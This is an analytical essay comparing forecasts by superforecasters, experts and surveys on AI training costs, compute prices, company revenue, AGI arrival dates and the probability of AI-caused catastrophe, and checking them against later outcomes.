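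The largest training run of 2024 was probably the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, and multiplying the lowest values gives about $130 million.

The central estimate is 11 times the superforecasters' median and 6.5 times the experts'. Even $130 million is nearly four times the superforecasters' median and more than twice the experts'. The two medians differ by a factor of 1.7, so the groups were closer to each other than to the outcome.

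Cotra's forecast, by contrast, was too high. In 2020 she forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, with $300 million as a conservative figure, and in 2022 she said a market downturn had made $1 billion a little less likely. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Those estimates cover only some models and spread the cost of hardware over its useful life, so a more expensive run may be missing. Even so, $1 billion was closer to the outcome, as a ratio, than either XPT median.

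The final training run also accounts for only a small part of a company's spending on model development. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, about $500 million of it on final runs for released models. The rest went on smaller experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Counting this other spending as part of an "experiment" would make the XPT forecasts look even lower.

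### Why the spending forecasts were low

According to the XPT teams' summaries of their reasoning, people with low forecasts mostly multiplied their estimate of the largest run's cost at the time by a modest factor. People with high forecasts started from what a company or government could afford, such as a technology company's budget or the cost of the Apollo programme, and assumed that spending would climb quickly towards that amount.

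The first method depends on knowing the current cost, and the teams got that cost wrong. One team wrote that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. But if Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train by August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. In that case, as Hadshar points out, the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million was already too low when they submitted it.

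The XPT forecasters could hardly have known GPT-4's cost, since OpenAI did not release the model until 2023. However, the question included unreleased models, and Cotra had argued that the largest secret training run probably cost two to eight times as much as the largest public one. Hadshar found no similar adjustment in the XPT teams' reasoning.

A rough calculation shows how much the starting point mattered. Epoch AI later estimated that the cost of training leading models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, $10 million in October 2022 grows to about $67 million by the end of 2024, close to the experts' forecast, while $50 million in August 2022 grows to about $385 million, close to the estimated cost of GPT-4.5. The near-exact match is partly luck, because the estimates use different accounting methods. Even so, someone who knew the growth rate but started from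 $10 million would have been too low by a factor of almost six.

Many participants also doubted that the growth could last. One team calculated that the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion if spending had stayed on trend, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The team concluded that costs had flattened, but the trend it used may have been too steep. An influential OpenAI analysis from 2018 had found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, while later work with more data found that it doubled about every six months. Costs could therefore fall far below the 2018 trend and still be growing very quickly.

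Other teams cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or suggested that researchers had been showing off and companies would soon stop paying for it. Some expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce the cost of a training run. Chips and algorithms did improve, but developers used the gains to train larger models instead of spending less.

In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One team inferred that a shortage of text would keep models small, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. A shortage of text did not limit models that soon. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on almost 13 trillion tokens, or word fragments, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). That is more than 2,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia.

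The sceptics were right that such growth has to end. Ten more years at 2.4 times a year would multiply costs by about 6,300, turning a $390 million training run into one costing about $2.5 trillion. But these participants forecast a slowdown that began almost at once, and an eventual limit is little evidence of a slowdown in the next two years.

### How discussion changed the experts' forecasts

Experts initially forecast much higher spending than superforecasters did. After discussion, the two groups' forecasts converged, mainly because the experts lowered theirs, which made them less accurate. The superforecasters raised theirs slightly and became a little more accurate.

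This evidence is weak because the XPT has few early forecasts and many experts dropped out, and some of the change may reflect who stayed. If the discussion did cause the change, two likely explanations are that experts deferred to people with a strong forecasting record or that they found the arguments for low spending more persuasive. Hadshar lists nine arguments for spending less than Cotra expected and four for spending closer to her forecast.

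Either way, the experts' original forecasts contained information that superforecasters lacked or gave too little weight, and much of that information was lost in the final medians. Someone who saw only the final medians of $35 million and $60 million might have thought the two groups' forecasts supported each other.

### The price of computation and training efficiency

XPT participants also forecast the lowest price of a fixed amount of processing speed. In Cotra's units, the superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. Her updated forecast for 2025 was more than five times as high, at 3.8 × 10¹⁸. By 2023, the best hardware already provided more operations per dollar than either forecast, and the actual figure was outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

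Much of the gap between the two forecasts came from the wording. The XPT question specified the retail price of a chip at release, whereas Cotra allowed for large companies paying two to three times less. But bad data also affected the XPT forecasts. The question's description linked to an outdated Wikipedia article, and many participants took their starting price from it, so some predicted future prices higher than those already available. One team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data and that its median was probably wrong for every date.

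The superforecasters' median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price of computation will halve every 4.1 years, while Cotra expected it to halve every 2.5 years. Our World in Data reports that computing speed per dollar has recently doubled about every 2.5 years. Cotra expected new technologies such as optical computing to keep prices falling. XPT teams discussed these too, but gave more weight to physical limits, scarce materials and a possible war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Cotra called the price forecast the least reliable part of her model, especially after 2040.

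The superforecasters expected faster gains in training efficiency than Cotra did. They forecast how much less computation developers would need to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, on the ImageNet set of labelled photographs. By May 2019, developers needed 44 times less. One team extended that trend and got a factor of 382 by the end of 2024 and 9,768 by the end of 2030. The median forecasts were lower because many participants expected progress to slow, but they still imply that the computation needed would halve every 1.6 years, compared with every two to three and a half years in Cotra's model.

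The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because Cotra was estimating progress towards a very general system, which she deliberately assumed would be slower than progress on a narrow task that researchers can target. The ImageNet question also depended on volunteers updating OpenAI's public table of results, and they could stop even if the technology kept improving. One team noticed that nobody had submitted a new entry, and some participants forecast no improvement for that reason.

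### What slow growth did to Cotra's model

The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest run doubles every 8.4 years, whereas Cotra assumed 2.5 years. Over ten years, the superforecasters' figure grows about 2.3 times, from $35 million to about $80 million, while Cotra's grows 16 times, from $1 billion to $16 billion. Cotra's figure therefore goes from about 29 times the superforecasters' to about 200 times.

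The next table gives the yearly growth rates that the forecasts imply. The XPT ranges run from the rate implied by each group's median 5th percentile forecast to that implied by its median 95th percentile forecast.

| Yearly growth | Superforecasters | Experts | Cotra | Past trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 32% | 140% |
| Training efficiency | 23–58% | 41–70% | 22–41% | 150% |

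The experts' and superforecasters' ranges overlap on both measures, and all of them are far below the past trend. The spending forecasts run to 2050, so a long slowdown could still lower average growth. But the superforecasters' median for 2050 works out to about $300 million, which is probably less than OpenAI spent on GPT-4.5 in 2024.

Cotra's model starts with an estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI, based on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. It then uses spending, prices and efficiency to estimate when someone could afford that much. With Cotra's own inputs, the probability that enough computation would be affordable by 2050 was about 46%. When Hadshar replaced three sets of inputs with the superforecasters' medians, that probability fell to about 20%, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The change to spending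 growth made the most difference.

Epoch AI built a similar model in 2023 that uses the way language models improve with scale to estimate the computation needed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with three sets of inputs. Epoch AI's own inputs gave a median date of 2036, the experts' gave 2052 and the superforecasters' gave 2065. The experts' and superforecasters' dates are 13 years apart even though their forecasts in the table look similar.

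These dates differ from the forecasters' own views. In a survey at the end of the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI (defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year) by 2070, while Cotra's model gives about 35% with the same group's inputs. Superforecasters would probably have rejected other parts of the model, especially its estimate of how much computation transformative AI needs. If that estimate is low enough, the model can produce a very early date even with the slow growth in spending that superforecasters predicted.

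### AI company revenue and public concern

In AI Digest's survey at the end of 2024, respondents forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

As with training costs, the starting figure was too low. The survey listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, an OpenAI figure from August 2024. According to Epoch AI, the correct total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, which would close roughly two-fifths of the gap.

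The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents wrote that they were extending a trend of revenue growing two to three times a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Some may have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of the higher annualised figure at the end of the year, but this probably explains little. Only two of the 33 written explanations clearly made that mistake, while nine explicitly referred to annualised revenue.

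The respondents were enthusiastic about AI, so the error is hard to attribute to general scepticism, which plausibly explains some of the superforecasters' low forecasts in the XPT.

By contrast, the same respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. They forecast what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The figure was around 0.4% in 2024, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the outcome was about 0.6%. Respondents were right that concern would rise, but a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

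A few respondents expected more than 5%, often because they thought job losses or worries about AI safety would attract attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others chose a small round number. The question also required people to rank technology above every other national problem, including the economy and immigration, so concern about AI could grow a lot without changing this figure much.

### LEAP's forecasts of data centres and AI research

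Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters closely agreed on data centre capacity in LEAP's fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The International Energy Agency put the total capacity of "hyperscale" data centres, those of at least 100 megawatts, at 36 gigawatts in 2024. For the end of 2030, the median expert forecast 92 gigawatts, the median superforecaster 86 and the median member of the public 83. The difference between experts and superforecasters was not statistically significant.

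All three medians also fall within the agency's projection of 62 to 108 gigawatts, and the superforecasters' median is almost exactly in the middle. Panelists who knew the projection may have stayed near it, in which case their agreement adds little to it. Their written reasons differed more than their forecasts. Some attributed the building boom to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies raise revenue without adding staff.

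The experts' median implies growth of about 17% a year from 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, and that AI data centres had reached 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity. These figures give some reason to think the forecasts may again be too low, but they can't settle the LEAP question, because hyperscale centres also do other work and newer chips do more computation with the same electricity.

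Panelists also forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems that the institute used as an indicator of how well AI could help to improve AI. The median expert expected the best score on its hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

However, a reader pointed out beneath the institute's post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three. One extra problem adds almost seven percentage points, so a modest improvement could look like a large one. The median forecast was badly wrong, but panelists disagreed widely, and a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

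Experts forecast the market value per employee of leading AI companies. The median rose from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030, an increase of about 40%, and to $32 million by 2040. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that it would be at least $21 million by 2026. Experts were therefore very uncertain about the value even a year ahead, although their central forecasts rose smoothly.

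The panel also forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. Although there was no trend among companies of that size to extrapolate from, the median dates were within two years of each other: 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters.

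## When human-level AI will arrive

Surveys and tournaments have used many definitions of the point at which AI will match people at most kinds of work. Forecasts of the date often differ more between these definitions than between experts and superforecasters.

### Arrival dates in the XPT

XPT participants forecast two versions of the threshold. One was "advanced AI", a single publicly known system that meets four conditions. It must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to tell it from a person, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in company job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

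The other version was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can do. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives these medians.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
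| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

Superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did, and thought it less than half as likely that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. But only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the Bostrom question, so their median on that question is one person's answer. Including experts from other fields raises the numbers to about 24 and 15. Just over 30 superforecasters answered each question.

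Superforecasters came to agree more during the tournament. The standard deviation of their dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the AI experts' rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' standard deviation fell by 42%, while the AI experts' roughly tripled. Discussion may have brought superforecasters closer to agreement without doing the same for experts, but in a group of five, one person changing their mind can produce a swing that large.

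Other forecasters expected human-level AI sooner than either group. When the XPT closed, the median forecast on Metaculus was 2028 for a weaker version of advanced AI and 2040 for a stricter one. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, gave a 31% chance that a system would pass a demanding Turing test by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. Experienced forecasters therefore don't always predict late dates, although Samotsvety, unlike the XPT's participants, answered after ChatGPT was released.

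The date of advanced AI is also an awkward measure of general ability, because it depends on whichever of the four conditions is met last. Current models can very probably answer the questions and write the programs. Meeting the other two conditions depends partly on whether anyone sets up the right Turing test and trains a leading model on an old Atari game.

### Different answers from the same group

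Between November 2022 and February 2023, the XPT's organisers surveyed 78 superforecasters and 59 experts, including 23 AI experts. This time they offered no rewards for accuracy and arranged no team discussion. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would. They also asked about transformative AI, again defined as AI that causes a year of more than 15% growth. A separate question asked about the same growth without mentioning AI.

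| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI (over 15% growth) by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Over 15% growth by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

Superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, although their median date for advanced AI was 2060. Some of this difference makes sense, because an AI system could pass the four tests without being able to replace every worker cheaply, and it could replace workers without making the economy grow by 15% in a year.

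The rest is harder to justify. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' 2050 and 2100 forecasts gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom will affirm by 2070 that AGI exists, three times their direct answer in the survey. Bostrom might accept a lower standard than full substitution for labour, but the survey's lack of rewards and discussion may also have mattered. ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 should, if anything, have pushed the survey answers towards earlier dates.

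The AI experts' answers about growth contradict each other. They gave a 15% chance of a year with 15% growth before 2070 but a 5% chance of one before 2100, even though any year before 2070 is also before 2100. The term "transformative AI" may have led them to imagine a world with powerful AI, while the question about output alone may have made them think about how unusual such growth would be.

Participants were inconsistent about AGI too. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only 26% gave it at least an even chance of arriving by 2070. Among experts, the figures were 61% and 36%.

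Experts expected earlier arrival than superforecasters on every one of these questions, though the size of the disagreement varied with the wording. AI experts' probability of 15% growth was about four times the superforecasters' for 2070 but less than twice as high for 2100.

### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

The AI Impacts surveys have far larger expert samples. In October 2023 the team emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered them $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the results with those of similar surveys from 2016 and 2022.

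Some respondents forecast when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Others forecast when machines will be able to perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers ("full automation of labor").

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
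| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

To get these dates, the researchers collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The 50% date is the date at which the average curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the median respondent's own 50% date.

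The predicted date for AI to do all tasks moved only one year in the six years to the 2022 survey, then 13 years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during those fourteen months. The 2023 survey added four venues, but they explain almost none of the change, because authors from the old and new venues gave nearly the same date.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet in the 2023 survey, the forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks, and the gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. That can explain the gap only if respondents ignored their instructions, because both questions told them to consider what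 would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but point to two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking first about a job that is hard to automate could easily lead respondents to forecast a later date for all occupations.

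A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability that AI could do all tasks, and their 50% date was 17 years away. The other half estimated the probability after a given number of years, and their 50% date was 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the 14-year difference between experts and superforecasters in the XPT.

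Respondents also estimated how far their own research area had progressed towards human-level performance since they joined it. If that pace held, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24-year forecast for all tasks than to the 93-year forecast for all occupations. This is some reason to take the task forecast more seriously, although reaching human level in most research areas would not mean reaching it in every task.

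Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. Epoch AI reports that 90% of the AI enthusiasts who answered AI Digest's survey a year later expected such machines by 2040. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than other researchers did.

In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey would be out soon. AI Impacts has since published a newer round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again.

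### How the milestone forecasts have turned out

No one can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but the same researchers also forecast dozens of narrower milestones, some of which AI has reached. Respondents to the 2016 survey did fairly well. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that AI had reached ten milestones by early 2023, while respondents had expected nine.

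The respondents' Brier score was 0.19, or 0.21 in another version of Levermore's analysis (2023), compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Lengthening or shortening every predicted wait by a factor of 1.5 would have made the score worse than 0.25. The respondents were therefore about right on the overall pace, but only modestly better than chance at predicting which milestones would come first. The analysis counts only public achievements, so companies may have reached other milestones in private.

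The 2022 survey looks less accurate than the 2016 survey. In *Through a glass darkly*, an essay on AI forecasting, Alexander (2023) argues that respondents often misjudged milestones that AI had already achieved. That casts doubt on the 2016 result too, because researchers who can't tell what AI can already do may have predicted the next six years correctly by luck. Respondents to the newer surveys predicted later dates for 15 of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, even though AI had improved a great deal in between.

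In 2023, researchers gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible for AI within ten years. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to. The other six tasks included routinely proving publishable mathematical theorems, including choosing what to prove, and solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of solving such a problem was later than 2047.

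OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than three years after the survey and more than 20 years before that date. The survey defined a task as feasible once a laboratory was within a year of doing it, so by that definition this task became feasible even earlier.

This forecast was also inconsistent with the others, because solving an open problem is a single task, and AI can't become able to do every task before it can do that one. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. They may have assumed that the tasks hardest for people would also be hardest for AI.

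Their software forecasts were closer. Researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that handles payments, or download and improve an open-source language model, from brief instructions. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI can often complete very large software engineering tasks if the results are easy to check. The length of such tasks that AI completes half the time is about 20 times that on METR's tests; the author had expected about four times. A payment website is a modest project by comparison, so AI has very probably reached that milestone on time or early.

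The mathematical results remove one of the obstacles that researchers expected to last longest. But "every task" also includes physical work. Researchers expected it to be more than ten years before AI could wire a house, and longer before it could replace surgeons. Those forecasts are not yet due.

### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

In LEAP's first wave, panelists considered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and resolves most customer complaints. But it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and almost all scientific breakthroughs still come from people.

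In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies between the slow and rapid ones. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert predicted 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

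Critics of the institute's original decision to report these shares as probabilities described a panelist who sees a 51% chance of spectacular, indisputable progress and a 49% chance of almost none. That panelist could answer 51%, to reflect their belief, or close to 100%, the share of the panel they think will most likely choose "rapid". The question doesn't make clear which answer to give.

One of the LEAP report's authors at first defended the use of probabilities, arguing that using the panel's later judgment to settle the question draws on the wisdom of crowds and lets the institute reward good forecasts where no objective measure exists. But the author agreed that the results should specify the "best matching" scenario, and the institute later reworded the results as shares of the panel.

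Another objection was that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and that panelists had no slower option. The same author replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. A longer list of scenarios would also have made the survey more tiring. But if people disagree that much about what current AI can do, two panelists could choose different scenarios while expecting the same future.

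Events since then have made the choice harder. AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 already go beyond the slow scenario's limit on breakthroughs, but the household robots in that same scenario may still not exist by 2030. Panelists will have to decide how much weight to give each part of the scenario.

### LEAP's forecasts of AGI

In LEAP's eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

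The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century, the experts' medians imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts also gave a 75% chance that AGI would arrive by 2065 if it arrives at all, which implies an overall 50% chance by around 2057.

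This threshold looks lower than the AI Impacts one, which includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet LEAP's experts gave a date no earlier than 2047, the year machine-learning researchers had given in 2023. LEAP's experts may have allowed time for the panel to agree that AGI had arrived. Another possible reason is that they include economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers.

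In LEAP, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did, whereas in the XPT they had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. The two projects used different definitions and different experts, so comparing them doesn't show how much either group changed its mind. LEAP also can't yet show how its AGI dates have changed, because the institute has repeated only one first-wave question, which was about AI's impact on society by 2040.

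That question used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology as important as agriculture, and level 10 is one comparable to the rise of humans. The table gives the average level expected by people who answered both times.

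| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. Because the same people answered both times, this is better evidence of convergence than the XPT's changes in spending forecasts. LEAP has no team debates, so the groups probably moved closer because both were reacting to the same advances in AI. However, about 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level.

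LEAP's panel gave these forecasts before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Once it arrived, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

The forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario had predicted faster progress on benchmarks than occurred in 2025. The group changed its date to an earlier one after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had expected almost the reverse order, with surgery automated before AI research, which they expected to be fully automated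 later than 2047.

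## Catastrophe and extinction

AI catastrophe is among the clearest examples of an event rather than a trend, and experts and superforecasters in the XPT disagreed about it more, in percentage points, than about any other topic. The organisers paid participants to debate it for four months, but most ended with forecasts close to their original ones. Several later studies examined why.

### The XPT's risk forecasts

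The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause each by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
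| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| *Experts' median as a multiple* | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| *Experts' median as a multiple* | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The 2030 forecasts suggest that the groups disagreed more because of the kind of question than because of the distant date. The ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities was several times larger for 2030 than for 2100. The difference in percentage points was smaller for 2030, but only because both groups gave such small probabilities. On another short-range question, the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024, the experts' median was less than twice the superforecasters'.

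The 200-fold gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction by 2030 means little, because few people can tell a one-in-a-million chance from one in a hundred thousand. The 35-fold gap on catastrophe is harder to dismiss, because the experts' 0.35%, roughly one in 300, is large enough to reason about.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by 2100, and less about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The experts' median probability was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction.

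In percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement calculated that the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by nuclear war, 0.55%, was 7.4 times the superforecasters', almost the same ratio as for AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement about AI therefore seems to be a broader disagreement about how easily anything could wipe out humanity.

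Superforecasters still took the risk from AI seriously. They thought AI was less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (2.13% against 4%), but about five times as likely to cause extinction. In surveys before and after the tournament, participants divided an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among different risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the danger differed eightfold. They also divided $50 billion on the assumption that nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. AI again got the largest share, except in the second survey, when superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk.

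### How much depends on when AGI arrives

Superforecasters expected advanced AI later than AI experts did, which might by itself explain their lower risk forecasts. In the survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction if AGI, or a year of more than 15% economic growth, arrived by 2070. The first row below gives these survey participants' original forecasts, so it differs slightly from the medians for the whole tournament.

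| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI (original forecast) | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, if 15% growth occurs by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if 15% growth occurs by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

When AGI is the milestone, disagreement about its date explains little of the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts. AI experts gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2070, about 1.5 times the superforecasters' 13%. Assuming it did arrive, the experts' probability of extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters'. Multiplying these two ratios gives a factor of about nine, which matches the gap between the groups' overall extinction forecasts of 2% and 0.225%.

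The date matters more when the milestone is 15% growth. AI experts thought such growth by 2070 was about four times as likely as superforecasters did, and extinction after it only three times as likely. On a ratio scale, this suggests that the date accounts for just over half of the disagreement with this milestone, compared with about a fifth with the other. These shares are rough because medians don't multiply exactly.

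Even that is uncertain because the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, whereas the later survey asked about extinction without naming a cause. In the tournament, the median superforecaster had already given a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median expert 6%. The groups gave the same numbers in the later survey when told to assume AGI. Superforecasters' estimates rose from 0.225% to 1%, but much of that rise could come from counting other causes.

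The gap is also smaller for later dates. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the experts' estimate is six times the superforecasters' for 2100 but only 2.3 times for 2200. Some superforecasters may have thought the danger from AI would take longer to materialise.

### The people who best predicted others' forecasts

The top fifth of each group under reciprocal scoring, which rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers, gave lower estimates than the group as a whole. Among superforecasters, the top fifth's median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. Among AI experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3%. If people who predict others well also predict the distant future well, this is a reason to prefer the lower estimates.

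Hadshar objects that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may simply know one another's views.

That doesn't directly explain why the best-scoring experts also gave low estimates. But people often assume others think as they do, so an expert who considers extinction very unlikely would predict low numbers for everyone, and would be right about superforecasters. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk made the corresponding error, overestimating other people's long-range forecasts. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people, too few to conclude much from.

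### Why four months of argument changed few minds

If participants had been impartially weighing weak evidence, they should have learned something from four months of other people's arguments. Karger and colleagues think participants were more likely looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and felt freer to do so on distant questions because they would not soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. They point out that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. However, the same pattern would appear if those people sincerely believed that AI will be fairly safe until it becomes much more capable.

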